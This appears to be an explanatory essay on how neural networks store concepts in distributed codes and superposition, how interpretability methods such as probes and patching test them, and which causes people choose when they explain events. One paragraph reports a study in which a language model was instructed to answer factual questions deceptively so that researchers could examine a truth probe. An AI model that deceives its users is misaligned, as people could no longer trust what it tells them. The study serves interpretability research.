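# Distributed representations in neural networks and the few causes of human explanation

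## Distributed codes and named factors

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its knowledge is in the strengths of the connections between units, and its information about a particular input is in the pattern of numbers across the units. People explain events, such as a bank refusing a loan or a chess move losing the game, by naming a few causes that they expect to matter in other cases too. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, try to match the patterns to such causes. It is uncertain whether they can, because a pattern of numbers need not divide into parts that have names.

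In this field, a neuron is a hidden unit of a network, one that is neither input nor output. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed curve. In the networks of the 1980s the curve was usually S-shaped, y = 1/(1 + e^−x), which keeps the output between 0 and 1. A layer is a set of neurons that compute in parallel from the numbers below them. "Activation" can mean either one neuron's output or the vector of outputs at a layer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the training procedure that was also used for later networks. It measures the error as half the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs, works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

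Modern language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each word or piece of a word, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the channel through which layers pass information to one another. *Talking Heads* studied two language models and found that their early layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents and later layers can use.

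The simplest code for a set of things gives each thing its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. They recommended distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. To illustrate the benefit, they described a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern shares many of the same active neurons, the network's predictions about gorillas change too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further weight changes tie the fact to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees. A local code needs extra machinery to do this, but it is easier to interpret because a single unit stands for each concept. Hinton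 and colleagues warned, however, that the resulting sense of understanding can be an illusion when the network's behavior depends mainly on interactions between units.

### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested whether a network could learn a useful distributed code without anyone designing it. The training data described two families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and a family tree of the same shape. A fact consisted of a person, one of twelve relationships (such as father, aunt or nephew) and whoever stood in that relationship to the person. Given Colin and "has-aunt", for instance, the network had to output both Margaret and Jennifer. The two trees yield 104 such facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them.

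Each of the 24 people had their own input unit, and so did each of the 12 relationships. Hinton chose this local code to make the problem hard. All pairs of people were equally similar in the input, so the network couldn't tell from it who was Italian or who was old. The person units fed six hidden neurons, so everything the network could use about the first person in a fact had to pass through six numbers. The relationship units fed another six neurons. Both groups fed a central layer of 12 neurons, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person.

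After 1,500 sweeps through the training facts, Hinton examined the weights from the 24 person units to those six neurons. Neuron 1 mainly encoded whether a person was English or Italian, a distinction that most of the others did not encode. Neuron 2 encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and neuron 6 encoded the branch of the family. Hinton had not labelled any of these properties in the data. The network learned them because they make the facts easier to compute. For example, a person's father is always one generation up and of the same nationality.

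No neuron in the group encoded the person's sex, which is one of the first things a human observer would mention. According to Hinton, this was because every relationship on the list already fixes the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds no information. Instead, one of the six neurons on the relationship side encoded sex. Hinton noted that if the list had included "spouse", the network would have been under more pressure to encode sex on the person side. The features a network learns depend on the task and need not be the ones people find salient.

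Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four missing facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are little evidence, but in every test the output also leaned slightly towards the matching person in the other family, reflecting the structure the two trees shared.

Hinton made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. Even then, he said what three of the six neurons encode but did not interpret the other three. The code for people was distributed. Colin, for example, is a pattern over six neurons, and neuron 1 takes part in the patterns for all 24 people. The code for nationality was close to local, since one neuron carried most of it. If nationality had also been spread over all six neurons, looking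 at them one at a time would have shown very little.

### Directions

Suppose training had mixed two of these properties across two neurons, A and B, whose activations can be negative. "Italian" is 1 for an Italian and 0 for an English person, and "old" is 1 for an old person and 0 otherwise. If A = (Italian + old)/√2 and B = (Italian − old)/√2, then on a graph with A and B as its axes, each property moves the activation along a line at 45 degrees to both axes.

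| Person | Neuron A | Neuron B | (A + B)/√2 | (A − B)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young, Italian | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Old, English | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Old, Italian | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A has the same activation for a young Italian and an old English person. Neuron B has zero activation for two people who have nothing in common. Neither neuron has a sensible name, but when suitably scaled, their sum is exactly "Italian" and their difference is exactly "old". A weighted combination of neurons, treated as one axis in the space of activations, is called a direction. The mixing is a problem only for a human observer who looks at one neuron at a time. The next layer loses nothing, because each of its neurons starts by computing a weighted sum and can use (A + B)/√2 as easily as A.

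In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) subtracted an image model's activation for a ball from its activation for a pink ball. The difference was roughly a direction for "pink". Adding it to the activation for an elephant gave approximately the activation for a pink elephant. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions or small linear subspaces. A network can have more of these directions than neurons if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

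### Decoding and use

When we name a cause, we make a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A causal factor is a variable that would change the outcome if an intervention changed its value. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, leaves the rest alone and lets the consequences follow. In the family-tree network, one could feed in Colin and "has-aunt", then set neuron 1 to the activation it has for Alfonso, Colin's counterpart in the Italian tree. If the later layers take nationality from neuron 1, the answer should move from Margaret and Jennifer towards Gina and Angela. Hinton's paper reports no such experiment. It relied on the incoming weights, which show what a neuron responds to but only indirectly show how the rest of the network uses its activation.

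The most common tool for finding features in larger networks, the linear probe, has the same limitation. To build one, a researcher records activations for many inputs, labels each input for some property, and fits a weighted sum of the neurons that predicts the label. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a simple formula can recover it. But some of that accuracy may come from what the probe itself has learned. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising which word is which, and that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. These tasks give word types random labels, and if a probe learns those just as easily, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about the concept.

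Even if a property passes that check, the network may not use it. For example, a probe could read nationality perfectly from a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, although that neuron affects nothing. To test whether the network uses a property, researchers intervene on its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In ablation, they set a neuron to zero or subtract the part of the activation that lies along a given direction. But the neuron may never be zero in normal operation, so a change in behaviour could reflect general damage. Patching avoids most of this problem by copying in an activation from a run on another real input.

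An example from the Stanford AI Lab shows how patching works. A network adds three numbers correctly, and someone suspects that it adds the first two first and that a particular hidden neuron holds this subtotal. Given 1, 3, 5, the network outputs 9. Given 4, 5, 6, it outputs 15, and the subtotal is 9. The first input is then run again, with the suspected neuron's activation replaced by its activation from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input would give by itself. Agreement on one pair of inputs is evidence for the hypothesis, and agreement on all pairs would establish that the neuron plays the role of the subtotal. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a small causal model correctly predicts interventions on a larger system, builds on swaps of this kind.

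Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probes and patching to the same network and found that each could give a positive result where the other did not. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. Such a model divides the image into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus an extra vector, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. They ran the model on an image with two objects, then on the same image with one object removed, and copied the activation of the remaining object from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though the object looks identical in both images.

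Probes recovered the count only weakly from those same middle-layer patches. In the final layers, probes recovered it from the object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token already exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping the token affected the output only near the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the object patches into the CLS token, so a swapped CLS token gets overwritten, while by the last layers the transfer is over and the count left in the patches is no longer used. They saw this pattern across 20 image pairs, but in only one trained model, and with three or four objects the patched runs often stopped short of the full count. A weak probe result therefore does not show that a component is unused, because the information may be partial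 or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

The gap is less absolute in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual True/False questions deceptively, and examined a probe for truth in the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked these features twice, by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Ablating these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating an equal number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When the features were ranked on one half of the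 data and tested on the other, the difference narrowed, with shared features flipping 12% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. A high probe weight was therefore a much better guide than chance to which features affect the model's answers, but a poor one compared with also passing the sensitivity test.

Other studies measured the mismatch differently. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed the usual probing method and tried to reconstruct a speech model's activations from known properties of the recording. In a model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds accounted for a negligible share of what the layers contained. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions for relations between narrower and broader concepts in all four language models it examined. In two Llama models,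 the directions worked relatively well both for decoding and for changing the words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, they often decoded reasonably well but had only weak control over the predicted words.

### What training rewards

Engineers train a network to make its outputs match a target. For a language model, the target is the next word in a text, and the error falls when the model gives that word a higher probability. This objective does not reward a network for using a short list of variables that people can name. Two networks that make the same predictions have the same error, even if one uses a thousand unnamed directions and the other uses ten that are easy to name.

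Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed mathematically that the objective does not fix the hidden activations of a linear network with one hidden layer. In such a network, the hidden activation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, but can change the hidden activations almost beyond recognition. To demonstrate this, they chose weights with which the network perfectly solved a task about a hierarchy of items while its hidden activations, plotted as points, drew the outline of an elephant.

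Keeping the weights small removes much of this freedom. Braun and colleagues proved that among solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the training data determine how similar any two items are in the hidden layer. Rotations and reflections remain free, however, and a rotation can turn a nationality neuron and an age neuron into the unreadable pair A and B. Hinton shrank the weights in a way that penalised the same sum of squares, so in a purely linear network this would not have aligned nationality with neuron 1. But the family-tree network was nonlinear. It applied an S-shaped curve to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would have changed the output. This may have favoured the readable arrangement, though Hinton did not test the idea.

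In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that such readable neurons should surprise us, because there is no prior reason to expect single units to carry discrete, meaningful contents. In a fully distributed network, every unit contributes to every content, and retraining with one example added or removed can change what each unit contributes. The argument concerns what we can assume before examining a network, so a given network may still have such units, as the family-tree network did. It also applies less to directions, which can stay the same while individual neurons change. Whether training forms nameable factors even though nothing requires them is an empirical question, and results from small networks already conflict.

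Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a researcher can display any neuron's activation over all positions as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. Its neurons show left-right symmetry from the early layers on, with separate neurons for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth and leave the rest intact. Kumar and colleagues trained the other network, which has the same architecture, from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. Its output looks identical, but its internal activations form a patchwork in which symmetry appears only at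 the output, and changing any one weight distorts the skull in ways that don't match any feature a person would name.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network has the same factors at an angle to its neurons, like "Italian" and "old" in A and B. They looked for better axes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and also varied the weights along random directions. The disorder remained in both tests, although such a search cannot rule out every possible set of axes. They compared only three pictures in detail, and visitors to Picbreeder had selected images they liked, whereas ordinary training has no such selection.

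## Which causes people cite, and how many they can use

Even the orderly skull network from Picbreeder has more working parts than anyone would list if asked why it drew an open mouth. Ordinary events also have too many causes to list. A collision at a crossroads would not have happened if either driver had stayed home, if either had met traffic, or if nobody had invented the car, yet people say that the driver who ran the red light caused it. Psychologists use the term causal selection for singling out one or two of the many factors that contributed to an event. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, distinguish it from discovering causes. They argue that someone could know exactly how a forest fire started and still have no view on whether the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen. Similarly, a researcher who had found every causal factor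 inside a network would still have to choose which ones to report.

### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people favour explanations with fewer causes. Participants played a doctor treating an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels and a Humel infection only the spots, so the sensible explanations are Tritchet's syndrome alone or the other two together. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation. That could simply be good reasoning, since catching one rare disease is usually more likely than catching two.

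Lombrozo therefore told 144 new participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, using eight different sets of numbers. In the most extreme set, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 610 had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. If the last two occur independently, about 504 aliens have both, which makes the pair about ten times as likely as Tritchet's syndrome. Even so, 39% of the 18 people who saw these numbers chose Tritchet's syndrome. Across all eight sets, participants' choices were consistent with using the numbers correctly but starting from the assumption that one disease was about four times as likely as two, though the data were compatible with anything from 2.3 to 6 times.

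Poor arithmetic does not explain this. On the next page, 69% of participants solved a problem that required the same calculation, and they were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the two diseases. Giving people the result, however, made a large difference. In a fourth experiment, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, and about 73 had both of the other diseases. When the questionnaire stated the figure of 73, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the second experiment, where the frequencies were the same but people had to work the figure out. Each group had only around 20 people, but the difference suggests that people use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't have.

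Choosing a simpler explanation can distort what people believe afterwards. In Lombrozo's third experiment, 108 participants learned how common the diseases were by looking at pictures of individual aliens, some of which showed a sign of disease. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, participants who chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who chose the pair estimated it at 8%. The true frequency was 7%. Lombrozo argues that the choice of explanation inflated the estimate, because people misjudged only this disease, and only when it was an unlikely explanation. Someone who accepts a one-feature account of a network might likewise overestimate how often that feature is active, although these experiments didn't test judgments about networks.

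### The match and the oxygen

Counting causes does not help when an outcome needs two of them and people still name only one. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen. Suppose that someone strikes a match with probability 0.1, that oxygen is present with probability 0.99, and that the two are independent. Fire then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. In 1,000 imagined versions of the situation, the expected counts are these:

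| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Match struck | 99 | 1 |
| No match | 0 | 900 |
| Oxygen present | 99 | 891 |
| No oxygen | 0 | 10 |

The match and the fire are both present or both absent in all but one case, while oxygen is present without a fire in 891 cases. Quillien and Lucas propose that people imagine other ways the situation could have gone, and judge a factor by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those possibilities. For the match, the correlation is (0.099 − 0.1 × 0.099)/√(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.099 × 0.901), or about 0.99. For oxygen, it is about 0.03, so people name the match.

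Quillien and Lucas add that people imagine possibilities close to what actually happened. In their model, each factor keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise takes a random value according to its usual probabilities. The table uses s = 0. With s = 0.73, the value that best fitted their experiments, people would imagine a struck match about 76% of the time instead of 10%. The correlations barely change, to 0.99 and 0.09.

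Oxygen is still a causal factor. Removing it would prevent all 99 fires, just as removing the match would, and its correlation with fire is low only because it is rarely missing. A feature that is active on nearly every input could be just as necessary to a network. Ablating the feature would show that it is necessary, but a person explaining a single output would probably leave it out.

If someone struck matches all day in a chamber that seldom contained oxygen, fire would correlate more strongly with oxygen than with striking a match, and people should name the oxygen as the cause. Which cause they cite depends on what they compare the fire with. Philosophers call an explanation contrastive if it answers "why this and not that?" On Peter Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other. To explain why the forest burned today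 and not yesterday, we cite the match somebody dropped today, since there was oxygen on both days. To explain why a match lit in the open air and not in a vacuum chamber, we cite the oxygen, since there was a match in both places.

Most everyday questions leave the alternative unstated, and listeners fill it in with what normally happens. Patching is contrastive too, because the choice of the second input limits which differences the experiment can find.

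Whether people see an action as normal depends on whether it is permitted as well as whether it is usual. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) describe an example in *Normality and actual causal strength*. A receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take one, leaving none when the receptionist needs to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but they are less likely to say so if both were allowed to take pens.

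Icard and colleagues explain such judgements with a different formula, which combines necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is whether the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, and sufficiency is whether the cause would still have produced the outcome if background conditions had varied. The formula weights sufficiency by P(C), the probability that people imagine the cause as present, and necessity by 1 − P(C). If the outcome needs both causes, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is P(A), the probability that the other cause is present. The strength of the cause is then 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A), which is 0.999 for the match and 0.109 for the oxygen.

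The formula also implies, less obviously, that an abnormal cause should seem weaker than a normal one when both causes occurred and either would have been enough. Necessity is then 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is just P(C). To test this prediction, Icard and colleagues gave people short stories and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that one of the two causes had produced the outcome. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and a motion detector goes off. Some participants read that two people were needed to trigger the detector and others that one was enough, and Billy either was or wasn't supposed to be there. After exclusions, 426 people judged stories about broken rules, and another 370 judged stories about unlikely events.

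| Story | Abnormal cause | Normal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule, outcome needs both causes | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Broken rule, either cause is enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event, outcome needs both causes | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely event, either cause is enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal appeared for both kinds of abnormality. It is hard to reconcile with the rival view that people call someone a cause because they blame that person, since Billy breaks the same rule in both versions. Blame may still have some influence. In the one broken-rule story with a good outcome, the rule-breaker gained less causal credit than in the other broken-rule stories, perhaps because people dislike crediting wrongdoers.

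In simple stories with two causes, the two formulas make the same predictions about when people will favour the abnormal cause. Quillien and Lucas devised games of chance in which the predictions differ. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with three or more coloured balls. Two urns have one coloured ball in ten, and the other two have nine in ten. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary for the win, and the formula from Icard and colleagues predicts that people will favour the likely draws. The 37 participants favoured the unlikely ones, rating them 6.45 out of 9 as causes of the win, against 5.35 for the likely ones, which fits the correlation account.

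In another game, the player drew one ball from each of three urns, in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls were coloured, and needed two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, people rated the 50% draw highest as a cause of the win, at 6.52, against 5.52 for the 5% draw and 5.12 for the 95% draw. In many imagined rounds, the 95% urn gives a coloured ball and the 5% urn doesn't, so the result depends on the 50% urn. When the player won despite missing on the 95% urn, people rated the 5% draw above the 50% draw, at 7.65 against 6.36. The urns and odds were the same in both cases, so the change is good evidence that people imagine possibilities close to what happened.

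Neither formula predicts people's ratings best in every game. In a third game, Icard and colleagues' formula had a correlation of 0.98 with average ratings, while Quillien and Lucas's had a correlation of 0.80. Both teams leave open whether people actually run through imagined cases. A different mental process could produce the same pattern of answers that the formulas predict.

### Causes that hold elsewhere

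Quillien and Lucas think people select causes this way because doing so picks out the causes likely to matter again in similar situations. The philosopher James Woodward has a related idea, stability. For Woodward, a causal factor need only make a difference to the outcome in some background circumstances. The relationship is stable if it holds across a wide range of them, especially ones we regard as normal or important. The blog post *Invariance* points out that a stable relationship need not resemble a law of nature.

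In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) tested whether ordinary people care how stable a causal relationship is. A shorter conference version gives an example. Sexual activity can lead to herpes and, through pregnancy, to deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, but we would normally cite it only when explaining herpes. The link to thrombosis disappears if the person is male, sterile or taking blood thinners.

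Stable causes are often also strong, so the experiments held average strength roughly constant. In the first, 182 participants read about lizard-like creatures called zelmos, some of which had eaten yona plants. Strength was the share of yona-eaters that developed sore antennas minus the share of other zelmos that did. In the stable version, this difference was 0.36 in one group of zelmos and 0.38 in another. In the unstable version, it was 0.83 for zelmos that drank salty water and 0.01 for those that drank fresh water, an average of 0.42. Participants agreed much less that eating yonas causes sore antennas when the effect depended on the water, even though its average strength was slightly higher.

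The unstable claim was true of only half the zelmos, which could explain why people marked it down. In a second experiment, with 393 participants, Vasilyeva and colleagues set the share that drank salty water at 30%, 50% or 70%. People still marked down the unstable relationship, and how much they did so did not depend reliably on how many zelmos it covered.

A third experiment gave 201 participants a realistic report that the vitamin folate had doubled average bone density compared with a placebo. In one version, folate worked equally well for carriers of two variants of a gene, and in the other it worked for only one variant. People who read the first version agreed more that folate increases bone density and were moderately more willing to consider taking it, by 0.42 standard deviations. Nobody knew which variant they carried, so the expected benefit was the same either way. But readers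 of the first version were not significantly more interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial, and the analysis left out a further 119 people who failed memory checks. The evidence that stability affects action is therefore weaker than the evidence that it affects what people call a cause.

Woodward also discusses proportionality, which concerns how specifically a claim describes the cause. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet one. If we explain the peck by saying the target was scarlet, we are too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. "Coloured" is too broad, since the pigeon would have ignored blue. "Red" is proportional because it separates the cases in which the pigeon would peck from those in which it wouldn't.

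By this standard, a complete list of activations is usually a poor explanation of what a network did. When the family-tree network names Colin's aunts, his exact pattern over six neurons is too specific, because a sibling with a slightly different pattern would have the same aunts. His nationality alone is too broad, so a proportional explanation would combine it with his generation and branch of the family. In a large network, the proportional cause may be a direction or a group of directions that nobody has a word for.

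### Two inputs or eight

None of the experiments so far asked people to keep track of more than four causes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) compared models with two and eight inputs. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The two-input model used the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The eight-input model gave those inputs the same weights and added six more. Each model explained 82% of the variance in prices, so a difference in accuracy could explain little of the results. Some participants could see the weights, while others used the model as a black box.

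People who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting the price it would give a new apartment, but they did not trust it more, as measured by how closely their own estimates followed its predictions. The experiment also tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom but two bathrooms, to which both models gave a high price. Participants who could see the weights were worse at spotting and correcting large errors than those who saw a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

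A short list of inputs therefore helped people predict the model's output, which is a different skill from noticing when it is wrong. Both models were far simpler than a neural network, which may have thousands of neurons in a single layer. If seeing a linear model's weights can distract people from noticing that an apartment is unusual, a faithful list of a network's active features could easily do the same.

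### Why explanations are short

Limited memory is the obvious reason people keep explanations short. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that adults can hold about four separate items in mind at once. The apartment results fit such a limit, and so does Lombrozo's finding that most people gave up the single-disease explanation once the questionnaire included the multiplied probabilities.

But memory doesn't explain which causes people choose. Anyone can keep both a match and oxygen in mind, or both Billy and Suzy, and people still rate one above the other. The claims about zelmos were equally long whether the relationship was stable or not. These preferences make more sense if explanations help people predict and act in new situations. A warning about matches will prevent more forest fires than a warning about oxygen, and a treatment that works for everyone is easier to use than one that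 works for an unknown half of patients.

The way people count causes also fits poorly with a pure memory limit. According to *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, they prefer explanations with fewer root causes, meaning causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. A chain in which one root cause produces three others gives people more to remember than two separate causes do, but it counts as simpler because it has only one root cause. Lombrozo also notes a statistical reason to favour simplicity: complex hypotheses can fit accidents of the data and then predict new cases badly.

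People sometimes prefer the more complex explanation. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects, as with the alien's symptoms. The preference was modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. Lombrozo also cites earlier studies in which the preference for one cause or two depended on how extreme the outcome was and whether it was good or bad.

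In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil argue that the results are mixed because people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. Lombrozo's diseases always produced their symptoms, so both explanations fitted the evidence perfectly and could differ only in how probable they were to begin with. Suppose Tritchet's syndrome produced both symptoms in only one sufferer in five. If 50 aliens had it and another 50 had both of the other diseases, 10 of the first group would show both symptoms, compared with all 50 of the second. The two-disease explanation would then be five times as likely, so people would be right to prefer it.

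Memory and usefulness are compatible explanations, because memory can limit how many causes people handle, while usefulness affects which ones they pick and when an extra one is worth the effort. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that stability mixes two virtues. Breadth is the range of circumstances in which a claim holds, and guidance is how well the claim helps us predict when the effect will occur. "Eating yonas makes antennas sore in zelmos that drink salty water" is longer than the version without the condition, but it gives better guidance. Likewise, if a feature made a language model refuse requests in English but had no effect in other languages, mentioning English in the explanation would be worth the extra words.

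## Why a network might store more concepts than it has dimensions

Human memory limits explanations to a handful of causes, and networks also have limited room, though more of it. A language model's residual stream has a few thousand dimensions, but its training text mentions far more people, places and chemicals than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models store information about people so obscure that there are presumably more such people than the models have neurons. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 4,000 dimensions could hold only 4,000 concepts.

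The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference because most concepts are absent from most inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, a list of neurons can't also be a list of causal factors, since there are more factors than neurons.

### A network that has to compress

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks and chose the features themselves. An input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If S is 0.95, each feature is active in one input out of 20. The network multiplies x by a weight matrix W to get a hidden vector h = Wx with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n. It then tries to recover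 the input:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature in the hidden space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU, a common replacement for the S-shaped curve of the 1980s, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training reduces the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts. In a network that identifies dog breeds, for example, errors about floppy ears would count heavily.

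Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest, however rare the features are. Storing an extra feature would reduce the error on that feature, but its overlap with the others would add at least as much error. With the ReLU, the number of features the network stores depends on how rare they are. In one series of experiments, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by pairing less important features in opposite directions. When they were very rare, even the most important features shared dimensions.

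*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one hidden number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and h = x₁ − x₂. The network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), which is correct unless both are active, in which case h is 0 and both outputs are 0. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Keeping only the first feature and always reporting the second as 0 gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 0.5 and worse when it is above. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with one feature dropped. The ReLU is essential, because the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

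Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this shape while varying how rare both features were and how important the second was, from a tenth to ten times the importance of the first. The network either dropped the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions, and the outcome changed abruptly as rarity and importance varied. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the result but found that the boundaries between outcomes were quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without biases exactly and found a further outcome when both features are common and important. The two weights are then nearly equal, so the network stores roughly the sum of the features and cannot separate them. Even when all features matter equally, a network may store more features than it has dimensions and still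 drop some, a phase that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls partial representation.

### Five features in two dimensions

With two hidden dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the best arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found was a regular pentagon. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Call the features A to E and give each a direction of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for directions 144 degrees apart. Set every bias to −0.309. The network then reads back these values when the active features have a value of 1:

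| Feature | Angle | Only A active | A and B active | A and C active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.691 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 72° | 0 | 1 | 0.309 |
| C | 144° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 216° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 288° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its neighbours B and E each receive 0.309, which the bias cancels. The totals for C and D are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The bias also reduces A from 1 to 0.691, and a feature that is active alone at 0.309 or less is output as zero. Trained networks offset this loss with longer directions. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a single fully active feature is output as 1.

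The scheme fails when A and C are both active. Each lowers the other's total by 0.809 and the bias subtracts another 0.309, so both totals are negative and both features read as absent. B, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each, so it reads 0.309 after the bias although it is inactive. A better method of reading the hidden vector would not help, because the directions for A and C add up to a vector that points exactly along B with length 0.618, the same vector that B alone would produce if it were active at 0.618. Someone inspecting this network would find evidence only for B, although the causes present were A and C.

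Half of the ten possible pairs are 144 degrees apart, so the scheme works only if features seldom occur together. Two or more features are active in about 2% of inputs when each is active 5% of the time, and in 81% when each is active 50% of the time. The features must also be about equally common. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and the network dropped the rare feature.

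### Room in many dimensions

For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps must add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. The pentagon, which has five directions in two dimensions, reaches this minimum of 7.5. Negative overlaps make up 87% of that total, and they do no harm when only one feature is active.

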